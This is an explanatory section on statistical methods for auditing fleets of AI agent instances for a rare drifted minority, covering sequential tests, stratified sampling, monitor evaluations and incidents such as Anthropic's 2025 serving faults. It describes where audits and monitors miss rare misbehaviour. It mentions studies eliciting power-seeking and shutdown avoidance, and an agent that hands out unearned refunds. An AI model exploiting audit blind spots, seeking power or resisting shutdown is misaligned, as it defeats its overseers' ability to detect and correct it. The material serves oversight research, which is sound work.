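The example fleet with 100 reads per instance gives these average results:

| Flags | Chance for a healthy instance | Instances expected without drift | Instances expected with drift | Surplus, in standard deviations |
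|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 9.5% | 9,521 | 9,598 | 0.8 |
| 2 or more | 0.46% | 464 | 523 | 2.8 |
| 3 or more | 0.015% | 15 | 47 | 8.3 |

The higher criticism statistic is the largest surplus, which here is 8.3. In Donoho and Jin's simulations, the 5% threshold is about 3.3 for 125,000 tests, so the auditor can be confident that the fleet contains drift. About 15 of the 47 instances with three or more flags are healthy, but the auditor cannot tell which ones from this statistic.

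The table stops at three flags because even without drift, one instance can have an extremely small p-value by chance and push the statistic very high. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend leaving out p-values below 1/*N*, which here excludes instances with four or more flags. At a strict false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, their simulated threshold is about 5 with this restriction and above 30 without it.

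The best cut-off is often higher than the typical drifted score. For a small separation, drifted scores are most common around *μ*, but Donoho and Jin show that their surplus is clearest around 2*μ*. Few instances of either kind score that high, but healthy scores become rare much faster than drifted ones. An auditor using higher criticism does not need to know the best cut-off, the prevalence or the separation in advance, because the statistic covers every cut-off. It reaches the detection boundary for all *β* between 1/2 and 1.

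At the example's *β* of 0.6, the maximum test needs a separation of about 1.8 in theory, against 1.5 for higher criticism. The gap is wider near 316 drifted instances and disappears below 18. Methods that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong entries on a list of suspects, need the same separation as the maximum test. They are designed to produce a reliable list, not to establish that drift exists.

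### What the theory means for 100,000 instances

The boundaries describe the limit as *N* goes to infinity, and they are not accurate at 100,000. The next table shows how many instances score above 4 in a fleet of 100,000, of which 100 have drifted.

| Separation | Rise in the fleet's total score, in standard deviations | Drifted instances above 4 | Healthy instances above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
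| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 16 | 3 |
| 3.7 | 1.2 | 38 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 84 | 3 |

At a separation of 1.5, where detection becomes possible in theory, the auditor would see almost no sign of drift, because no cut-off gives a surplus above about 0.6 standard deviations. At a separation of 3 the drift is obvious, because 19 instances score above 4, compared with three in a healthy fleet. The practical threshold for this fleet is nearer 3 than 1.5. In every row, the fleet's total score stays below the 3.3 standard deviations that a pooled check needs to keep false alarms and misses at 5% each.

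The figure of 3.7 for naming most drifted instances also needs correcting. At that separation, the cut-off that minimises mistakes is about 3.7 too, and it catches only half of the drifted instances, along with about ten healthy ones. Naming nearly all the drifted instances takes a separation of 5 or more.

Donoho and Jin warn that the *N* needed can become enormous near the boundary. In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores had a separation of 2, and higher criticism clearly distinguished this from pure chance. The example fleet has the same prevalence and separation but a tenth as many instances, so an auditor could expect a largest surplus of only about 1.4 standard deviations.

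### When flags are few

The normal distribution also describes small counts poorly. No instance can have fewer than zero flags, and a healthy instance that averages one flag will occasionally have five. Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, found that the detection boundary for counts is the same as for normal data if the expected number of events per healthy unit is much larger than ln *N*, which is 11.5 for the example fleet. *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts* (2024) gives a matching boundary for the extreme case in which only a handful of counts are unusual.

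A healthy instance would need about a year to collect ln *N*, or 11.5, flags, so an auditor who wants an answer this month has to work with expected counts well below ln *N*. Arias-Castro and Wang show that the maximum test is then as good as any other throughout the sparse range, at least in the limit. If the expected count for a healthy instance is one flag, their result puts the boundary for drifted instances at about (ln *N*)^*β*, or 4.3 flags. The expected count for drifted instances in the example fleet is 20, well above that boundary.

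If the expression rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, a drifted instance would average five flags a month. About three of the hundred drifted instances would still reach ten flags, which almost no healthy instance does. The auditor would have a roughly 95% chance of learning that drift exists, but about 97 drifted instances would remain unidentified.

A few readings per instance can be too few to detect a drifted minority, however extreme the drift. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2013), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, studied yes-or-no outcomes that occur half the time by default. If fewer than √*N* of *N* units are unusual and the number of readings per unit is far below ln *N*, every test fails as *N* grows. For example, suppose an auditor gives each of 100,000 instances three probes that healthy instances fail half the time. About 12,500 healthy instances would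 fail all three, with a standard deviation of about 105, so a hundred drifted instances that always failed would be lost in the variation. Probes that healthy instances almost never fail avoid this problem.

### When the healthy rate is unknown

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows how often healthy instances lapse. In practice the auditor has to estimate this rate, perhaps from fresh copies doing the same work or from the fleet itself. In *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016) calculated how much harder detection becomes when the rate is unknown. Their question came from the problem of finding a heavy coin in a bag of ordinary ones, but the result applies to any fleet that fits the mixture model.

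If the auditor knows the prevalence, the healthy average and the drifted average, the number of scores needed to detect the mixture is roughly proportional to

1 / (*π*² × *μ*²).

If all three are unknown and the separation is at most one standard deviation, the auditor needs at least a number proportional to

1 / (*π*² × *μ*⁴).

The paper calls this "quadratically harder". Halving the separation multiplies the work by four when the parameters are known and by 16 when they are not. At a separation of one tenth of a standard deviation, not knowing the parameters multiplies the work by about 100.

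Drift raises the average score by *π* × *μ* and slightly increases the variance, by about *π* × *μ*². An auditor who knows the healthy average can detect drift from the higher average. Without that knowledge, the auditor can't tell from the average alone whether a minority has drifted or every member of a uniform fleet lapses a little more often, as with the 2% change in the healthy rate. Only the change in variance, or more generally in the shape of the distribution, distinguishes the two, and when *μ* is small this change is much harder to detect than the change in the average.

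With one yes-or-no reading per instance, there is no spread to examine. A fleet with 100 drifted instances and a uniform fleet with a lapse rate of 0.1019% give exactly the same distribution of results, so an auditor could not tell them apart however many instances were sampled. Jamieson and colleagues find that when the two kinds of instance are well separated, not knowing the parameters makes detection only slightly harder. Detection is then about as hard as coming across one unusual instance. The complete monthly records of the example fleet fit this second case, because the healthy lapse rate can be estimated from the 99,900 healthy instances and the drifted instances have rates far from it.

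Errors in the assumed baseline can also make a result look far more certain than it is. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review applies higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in patients with two types of leukaemia and reports a score of 6.1. If the gene scores followed the textbook normal distribution, chance would produce a higher criticism score that high about once in 20,000 trials. Donoho and Jin then shuffled the data to remove any real differences and recalculated the score 1,000 times. Judged against these shuffled results, chance would produce a score that high about once in 100 trials. An auditor can take the same precaution by computing the score for a set of fresh instances, or for records from before any drift could have occurred.

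### The Claude serving faults of 2025

Pooled checks failed at Anthropic in August and September 2025, when three faults in its serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August.

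The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic among its servers misrouted many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

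Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, and sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Their reports contradicted each other, although each was accurate about the user's own sessions.

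Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and *canary* releases, in which a change goes to a small group of users first. It gives several reasons why these missed the faults. The evaluations did not capture the problems users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. They were also noisy, and the company says it relied on them too heavily. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

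Anthropic did not publish failure rates, but an invented example shows how hard it would have been to detect the misrouting with a pooled benchmark. Suppose Claude normally fails 10% of the tasks in a test, and a misrouted request fails 20% of the time. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. Detecting that increase with a 5% false-positive rate and a 5% false-negative rate takes about 1.5 million test runs, compared with about 4,000 if 16% of requests are misrouted. The same arithmetic applies to a canary release, which is a small sample, unless someone breaks down its results.

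Comparing results by server type would have been much more effective, since every misrouted request went to the wrong type. But engineers would have needed either to suspect the servers or to compare them routinely. Because routing was sticky, grouping results by user would also have shown some of the clustering, but less clearly. For drift in an instance's own memory, the natural comparison is between instances. An operator who keeps only fleet-wide totals can't catch either kind of problem while it is small.

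These were infrastructure faults rather than drift in Claude's values, since a fresh instance sent to the wrong server would have given the same poor answers. The statistical problem is the same for drift because a small group of bad instances affects an average just as a small group of bad servers does. But people may not discover drift the way they discovered these faults. Complaints increased sharply after the share of misrouted requests grew twentyfold, whereas drift may stay at 0.1% for months, and users may like what a drifted instance does.

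As a remedy, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It has since had a similar problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the new complaints to three product changes, all fixed by 20 April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users again reported very different symptoms.

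One of the three changes affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, the software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes the company's finding that the software instead kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A tester who worked through a new session without a long break would not have seen the fault. To find it by sorting sessions, an operator would have had to separate those with a long pause from those without one.

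Complaints that vary from user to user don't always come from a single hidden group. OpenAI investigated similar reports about its coding agent in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that the investigation found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. It did find several smaller issues and some gradual changes in behaviour, partly because new features such as compaction had encouraged people to use the agent differently.

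## Choosing which instances to inspect as evidence comes in

In the audit plans so far, the auditor decides in advance how many instances to draw at random and reads the same number of interactions from each, even though most look healthy from the start. The auditor can save reads by leaving an instance early if it looks healthy and reading on if it doesn't (*adaptive depth*). This saves reads wherever the drifted instances are. An auditor with some idea of where drift occurs can save even more by opening more instances from the groups that seem riskier (*directed selection*), but if that idea is wrong, the audit may do worse than a plain random sample.

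### The most biased coin

Computer scientists study adaptive depth with an imaginary bag of coins. Most of the coins are "light" and rarely come up heads, while a few "heavy" ones come up heads more often. A player draws coins, tosses each as often as they like, and tries to identify one heavy coin with as few tosses as possible. In an audit, a coin is an instance, a toss is a read, and heads is a flag. In the example fleet, 0.1% of the coins are heavy. With a perfect monitor, heavy coins come up heads 2% of the time and light coins 0.1% of the time.

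The model assumes that reads from one instance are independent, so an auditor should pick interactions at random from the month's record. If the auditor reads them in order, a problem that lasted one afternoon could produce several flags in a row.

*Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) gives the best strategy for a player who knows the prevalence and both rates. After each toss, the player updates the coin's *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of its results if it is heavy divided by their probability if it is light. The player then tosses the coin with the highest ratio. An unopened instance has a ratio of 1. A flag multiplies the ratio by 0.02/0.001 = 20, and a clean read multiplies it by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.98. After a single clean read, an instance ranks below every unopened one, so the auditor moves on to another instance.

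Suppose the auditor reports an instance once it is at least 90% likely to have drifted. In a very large fleet with the example's rates, the first report would take about 60,000 reads on average, spread over about 50,000 instances. No strategy can do much better. Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, proved that a reliable search for one drifted instance takes at least about

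1/(*π* × *D*)

reads when drift is rare and hard to see. Here *D* is the average amount by which one read from a healthy instance lowers the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the example *D* is 0.0162, so the minimum is about 62,000 reads, or slightly fewer if the auditor accepts an occasional wrong report.

If opening an instance takes as much work as 100 reads, as in the earlier calculation, the auditor should do more reads on each instance before moving to another.

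### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that does this, the *sequential probability ratio test*, originally for inspecting manufactured goods. For one instance, the test works as follows.

1. The auditor states two hypotheses. Here, a healthy instance produces flags in 0.1% of its interactions and a drifted one in 2%.
2. The auditor chooses two error rates, such as a 10% chance of missing a drifted instance and a 0.01% chance of reporting a healthy one. Over the whole example fleet, these rates would lead to reports on about 90 drifted instances and at most ten healthy ones.
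3. A running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, starts at zero. Each flag adds ln 20, or 3.00, and each clean read subtracts 0.0192.
4. The auditor drops the instance when the score falls to ln(miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)), which is −2.30. The auditor reports it when the score reaches ln((1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate), which is 9.10. Between these limits, the auditor reads on.

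The auditor drops an instance with no flags after 120 reads, and each flag extends that limit by 156 reads. A report requires at least four flags, and four are enough only if they come within roughly the first 150 reads.

About 89% of healthy instances show no flag in 120 reads. Some of the others need many more reads, so the average for a healthy instance is 2.30/*D*, or 142 reads. A drifted instance needs a little over 200 reads on average.

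A fixed plan with similar error rates requires reading 398 interactions from every instance and reporting instances with five or more flags. It misses 10% of drifted instances and reports 0.006% of healthy ones. With fewer reads, it would either miss more drifted instances or report too many healthy ones. Wald's test saves almost two thirds of the reads because it requires few reads from instances that are plainly healthy. The theorem behind this advantage is that, among all tests with error rates no higher, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average under either hypothesis. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites this theorem and applies Wald's test to checking whether AI agents still pass their tests often enough.

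The test has also proved useful for finding rare bad cases among people. In 2003, statisticians showed that it could have flagged Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered patients, well before the authorities identified him.

The auditor saves fewer reads on doubtful cases. If an instance's flag rate is 0.64%, between the healthy and drifted rates, its score tends neither up nor down, and the auditor would need about 400 reads on average for it to reach either limit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found the same pattern when testing whether a service had replaced a language model in 30% of its answers. A sequential test needed about 28 queries to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to detect an unrelated model. When the only difference was a setting that controls randomness, the test reached a decision within 200 queries less than 1% of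 the time. An auditor should therefore set a maximum number of reads and record cases still unresolved at that point as undecided.

An auditor can't get the same savings by repeating an ordinary test after every read and stopping when the result looks convincing. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 audits in which the evaluator recalculated a standard 95% confidence interval after each of 3,000 episodes. The interval contained the true value after every episode in only 53.5% of the audits. An interval designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but it was wider.

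### How much a fixed depth costs

The next table compares three rules for searching until the first report, again in a very large fleet with the example's rates. More than 90% of the reports are correct under each rule.

| Rule | Average reads per healthy instance | Instances opened | Interactions read | Total cost in reads, if opening an instance costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 398, report at five flags | 398 | 1,040 | 415,000 | 520,000 |
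| Wald's test with a 10% miss rate | 142 | 1,060 | 152,000 | 258,000 |
| Move on after the first clean read | 1.2 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 5.1 million |

Accepting a miss rate of about 25% would further reduce the effort Wald's test requires by about 8%. This agrees with the earlier finding that the audit requiring the least effort misses roughly a fifth of the drifted instances it inspects.

To have a 95% chance of finding drift in the example fleet, the auditor needs to inspect about 3,280 instances if the test misses 10% of drifted ones. Inspecting them takes about 470,000 reads with Wald's test and 1.3 million with the fixed plan.

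The theoretical gap between fixed and adaptive searches depends on the fixed depth. Malloy and colleagues prove that, at the best fixed depth, a fixed search needs more reads than an adaptive one by a factor that grows like ln(1/*π*) as drift becomes rarer. In the example, ln(1/*π*) is 6.9, and the fixed plan in the table takes about seven times as many reads as the rule that moves on after one clean read. The match is this close partly by luck, since the theorem leaves out constant factors.

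A fixed depth that is too shallow is far worse. Jamieson and colleagues show that it can multiply the number of reads by 1/*π*, which is 1,000 here. With only one read per instance, the auditor learns only the fleet's overall flag rate, so the search becomes the pooled check. That check needed about 30 million reads, 500 times as many as the best adaptive search.

These bounds are useful for comparing methods but not for planning an audit. Chandrasekaran and Karp also guarantee a maximum number of reads for their own strategy. For the example fleet, that maximum is about 180 million, more than the fleet's monthly traffic, although the strategy actually needs about 60,000.

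### When the rates are unknown

An auditor rarely knows the prevalence, but Wald's test tolerates a wrong guess fairly well. If the auditor planned for a hundred drifted instances in the example fleet and only ten had drifted, the test would report about nine of them and up to ten healthy ones, so perhaps half the reports would be wrong. Planning for the lower prevalence raises the upper limit from 9.10 to 11.4, which adds about 50 reads for each drifted instance and almost none for healthy ones. Malloy and colleagues therefore advise guessing too low rather than too high.

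An unknown drifted rate is harder to handle, because the size of each step in the score depends on it. Malloy and colleagues propose *sequential thresholding*, which requires knowing only the healthy rate. The auditor reads in rounds and, after each one, keeps only the instances whose results in that round look unusual for a healthy instance. They compare this to the search for extraterrestrial signals, where astronomers test a frequency up to five times and move on as soon as one reading is too weak.

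A version for the example fleet might have four rounds of 100 reads each, dropping any instance that gets no flags in a round. A healthy instance would have a 0.008% chance of surviving all four rounds and would take 110 reads on average. An instance with the example's 2% rate would have a 57% chance of surviving. The first report would come after about 171,000 reads, slightly more than with Wald's test, but 13% of reports would be wrong.

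The auditor can also estimate the drifted rate during the audit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a likelihood ratio that replaces the assumed failure rate with an estimate from earlier results. The false-alarm guarantee holds whenever the audit stops, as long as the auditor makes each estimate before seeing the next result.

An auditor who knows none of the rates can still search adaptively. The method of Jamieson and colleagues first reads many outputs from each of five random instances and takes the lowest flag rate among them as the healthy rate. It then searches as if drift were common and obvious, and if it finds nothing, repeats the search assuming drift is rarer or less obvious. In theory, not knowing the rates increases the sampling required only by logarithmic factors, the largest of which is about 15 in the example. If the auditor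 reads a fixed number of outputs per instance, not knowing the rates can instead lead to the quadratic penalty described earlier.

Adaptive depth also helps with estimating prevalence, though less than it helps with finding a single case. Lee and Valiant (2021), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, studied a similar problem in which paid workers give unreliable answers about records in a database. Their method stops asking about ordinary records early and collects more answers about the rare ones that look positive. They proved that any fixed plan needs about ln(1/*π*) times as many answers. However, adaptive depth doesn't reduce the number of instances needed, so estimating the example fleet's prevalence to within half its true value still takes about 13,300 instances. Wald's test reduces only the reading, from about 5.3 million interactions to 1.9 million.

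### Drawing more from the riskier groups

In directed selection, the auditor uses clues about instances to choose which ones to inspect. An instance with a long history or a large memory has had more opportunities to store something harmful, and in experiments with frozen memories, violations tended to increase as memory accumulated. Unusual tools give an instance more ways to depart from approved behaviour, and user complaints may point directly to a problem.

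Statisticians call the groups *strata*. If the auditor inspects *nₕ* instances from stratum *h*, where the prevalence is *πₕ* and an inspection recognises a drifted instance with probability *sₕ*, the detection probability is

1 − Π (1 − *πₕ* × *sₕ*)^*nₕ*,

with the product taken over all strata. The exponent shows where the next inspection does most good, which is wherever *πₕ* × *sₕ* is highest. If inspections work equally well everywhere, an auditor who only wants to detect drift should put the entire budget into the stratum with the highest prevalence until it runs out of instances.

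Suppose the operator of the example fleet puts 10,000 instances in a high-risk stratum and the other 90,000 in a low-risk one, and can afford 1,000 ideal inspections. The table shows the detection probability for different allocations, depending on how many of the hundred drifted instances are in the high-risk stratum. (It allows for the finite size of the strata.)

| Inspections in high-risk / low-risk stratum | Good guess: 60 drifted instances are high-risk | Useless guess: 10 are | Wrong guess: 2 are |
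|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole fleet | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 500 / 500 | 96% | 64% | 48% |
| 800 / 200 | 99% | 64% | 32% |
| 1,000 / 0 | 99.8% | 65% | 19% |

With a good guess, the auditor could reach 95% by inspecting about 490 high-risk instances instead of 2,950 random ones. Adding Wald's test would reduce the number of interactions to read to about 77,000. A useless guess does no harm, because inspecting a stratum with an average share of drifted instances is as effective as sampling at random. A guess does harm when it directs the auditor to a stratum with a below-average share.

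An auditor can guess wrong about which instances are likely to have drifted. A customer-service agent that learned to give unearned refunds would probably draw few complaints, so an auditor who relied on complaints would look elsewhere. An operator may also have reviewed its oldest instances several times and repaired the drifted ones, leaving most of the remaining drift among newer instances.

### Correcting the estimate of prevalence

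Directed selection biases estimates of fleet-wide drift based on a simple count. With the good guess and the 800/200 allocation, the auditor finds an average of 4.9 drifted instances among the 1,000 inspected. Applying that rate to the whole fleet would give an estimate of about 490 drifted instances, nearly five times the true number.

The remedy is to weight each find by the inverse of its chance of selection. If *φᵢ* is the probability that the plan selects instance *i*, the estimated number of drifted instances is

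Σ 1/*φᵢ*, summed over the drifted instances found.

A high-risk instance has an 8% chance of selection, so each high-risk drifted instance found counts as 12.5. A low-risk instance has a 1 in 450 chance, so each low-risk drifted instance found counts as 450. The average estimate is (4.8 × 12.5) + (0.089 × 450) = 100, which equals the true number.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single audit. Most audits with this allocation find no low-risk drifted instance and estimate a total of about 60, while roughly one in eleven finds one and estimates about 510. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 137, compared with 99 for 1,000 random draws from the whole fleet. The 500/500 allocation is better than random draws for both estimation and detection, with a standard deviation of 91 and a detection probability of 96%. For estimation alone, the best split is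 about 290 high-risk and 710 low-risk inspections, which gives a standard deviation of 84. An auditor who wants to detect drift should therefore concentrate on the high-risk stratum much more than one who wants to estimate the number of drifted instances.

Ameur and colleagues combine the weights with a prediction for every case. Applied to instances, their estimate of prevalence is the average over the whole fleet of

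*mᵢ* + (*Rᵢ*/*φᵢ*) × (*Yᵢ* − *mᵢ*).

Here *mᵢ* is the predicted probability that instance *i* has drifted, perhaps from a monitor. *Rᵢ* is 1 if the auditor inspects the instance, *Yᵢ* is 1 if it has drifted, and each is 0 otherwise. Good predictions reduce the variance, and the average stays correct even when predictions are bad, provided that the auditor knows every *φᵢ* and the inspections are accurate.

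The main simulation compared four agents. The usual method corrected an automated judge using a single sensitivity and specificity for all four. Its estimated success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With weighted random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. The choice of which cases to audit mattered much less. In a related test, the variance of uniform random auditing was only about 8% higher than that of the best possible allocation.

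### Reserving some inspections for random draws

Weighting works only if every instance has some chance of selection. With the 1,000/0 allocation, the estimate would settle around 60 however many times the auditor repeated the audit, because it would never include the 40 low-risk drifted instances. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for parts of an agent's behaviour that existing records rarely or never cover. Collecting more records in the same way cannot fill a gap where the chance of observation is zero. This is one reason to reserve part of the budget for random draws from the whole fleet, or at least from every stratum.

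Another reason is that evidence from the cases an auditor already watches may not reveal problems in the rest. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers teams that release changes to a language-model system based on offline tests and run live experiments on only some of them. In one simulation where test results stopped predicting real outcomes, a monitor that relied on the remaining live experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. The paper concludes that monitors that use fewer resources can't replace a small random audit of the changes released without an experiment.

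The case against a reserve is that it takes inspections from places where they would probably find more. If the guess is good, the loss is small, since moving 200 of the 1,000 inspections to the low-risk stratum reduces detection only from 99.8% to 99.4%. But a small reserve also gives little protection if the guess is wrong, so it can reassure an operator more than it should. In that case, those 200 inspections raise detection from 19% to 32%, which is still half of what a random sample achieves.

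Instances may also be rated low-risk because they can do little damage. An operator who puts every instance with access to payments in the high-risk stratum could reasonably accept more drift among instances that only summarise documents.

The number of random inspections reserved for the low-risk stratum should therefore depend on how much drift the operator can tolerate there, not on a fixed percentage of the budget such as 5% or 20%. If the operator can tolerate drift in up to 1% of instances, 300 inspections give a 95% chance of detecting drift at that level. If the limit is 0.1%, the same chance requires almost 3,000 inspections, about as many as a random audit of the entire fleet. In that case, directed selection can add to the random audit but can't replace it.

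### Recent tests on AI agents

Researchers have begun to test ways to allocate limited resources for auditing AI agents. The three methods below have different goals, and none is designed to find a few drifted instances in a large fleet.

Li and colleagues estimate an agent's average performance by choosing trials to supplement existing records, so that the combined data resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. Their method minimises the sum of *d*²/*q* over all situations, where *d* is a situation's share of the agent's future activity and *q* is its share of the combined data. The sum is smallest when *q* equals *d* everywhere. The method improved estimates in two simulated environments and in a driving study with records from Waymo, the driverless-car company. However, matching ordinary use is a poor goal for detecting rare drift. If one interaction in 50,000 would show the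 drift, a perfectly matched set of trials would include only one such interaction per 50,000 trials.

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing groups of agents that work on one task and pass results to each other. The method chooses which outputs an auditing model should check when it can make only a fixed number of checks. It gives each output a weight equal to the number of rounds since anyone last checked the agent that produced it, multiplied by the number of outputs an error in it could reach, counting the output itself. It then places the checks where they most reduce the total unchecked weight.

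On a test of coordination between agents, attacks cut the group's average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and *BRA-Audit* brought it back to 0.82. A heavier method, in which agents check each other every round, scored 0.84 but used 65,800 tokens per task, compared with 54,500 for *BRA-Audit*. Across all the tests, *BRA-Audit* used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than heavier methods. These scores measure how well the group completes its task, not the share of faulty agents the auditor identifies. The weights suit connected agents, but instances that serve separate users have no downstream outputs to protect, so only the time since the last check would matter.

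*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) is closer to the present problem. Simple rules select some of an agent's actions, and a language model examines only those. A second language model uses training examples to improve the rules and the first model's instructions, balancing detection, false alarms and cost. The test used 149 recorded runs of agents on workplace tasks.

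| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Check selected actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Check selected actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned method used 69% fewer tokens, but its detection rate was about nine percentage points lower. This is a good trade-off for an auditor who can only sample. With the tokens needed to check every action in 1,000 runs, the auditor could selectively check about 3,270 runs and would detect almost three times as many unsafe ones.

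The detection rates depend partly on refusals, because Zhang and colleagues counted a detection when the auditing model declined to examine a record, as it sometimes did. Fourteen of the tuned method's 59 detections came from refusals alone. If refusals are not counted, the tuned method's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the rate for checking every action could be as low as 64.2%.

The balance of the test set matters more for a fleet audit. It contained 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, so 54% were unsafe. At that share, about 94% of the tuned method's flags were correct. If 0.1% of runs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1% of flags would be correct, for the reason given in the discussion of false alarms.

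The error rates might not stay the same, either. The 5.9% false-alarm rate comes from four false alarms in 68 safe runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set, the tuned method flagged 24.2% of safe runs. The token savings would also change, and might grow. In two simulated systems, the selective method used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than checking everything, and most of the saving came from harmless records, which would make up most of the records in a real fleet.

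A balanced test set contains enough unsafe runs to measure sensitivity efficiently, but too few safe runs to measure the very low false-alarm rates needed when drift is rare. Even if the method had flagged none of the 68 safe runs, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 4.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe runs with no false alarms.

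## Inferring the worst instances from those already inspected

The searches described so far find drift only when the auditor inspects a drifted instance. If 1,000 inspected instances all pass, the auditor can put an upper limit on how many of the others have drifted, but doesn't learn how badly the worst of them behaves. Some of the 1,000 may have passed only narrowly, though, and these near misses could be a clue to what the other 99,000 contain. Researchers have developed methods for using such clues with single models. If these methods worked for fleets, an auditor could learn about drift rarer than the design prevalence, and the first premise of the argument for a modest audit would matter less.

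### Scoring near misses

A single test usually can't distinguish an instance that misbehaves in 1% of runs from one that never misbehaves. The auditor can tell them apart by running the same probe many times and recording the share of runs that bring out the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for queries to a single model. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*.

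Checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its top answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

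Even a company with a lot of data can't count very rare failures directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its estimates of how often the new model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Forecasting anything rarer requires an assumption about how rare failures relate to common ones.

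### From the ten highest scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Their method has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero. A probability of 0.1% scores −1.93, 1% scores −1.53 and 50% scores 0.37.
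3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share *S* of all queries would score higher than each. For the highest of 1,000 this is about one in 1,000, for the second highest about two in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*. The score at that point, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

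The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues' only argument for expecting a Gumbel here is an informal analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is their tests.

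The main test used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Forecasts of the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the sampled queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, because ordinary queries determine its forecast of extreme ones.

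The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

In another experiment, which more closely resembles a fleet, they wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and used multiple-choice questions to test for actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability on a question were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no sampled system prompt had reached 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

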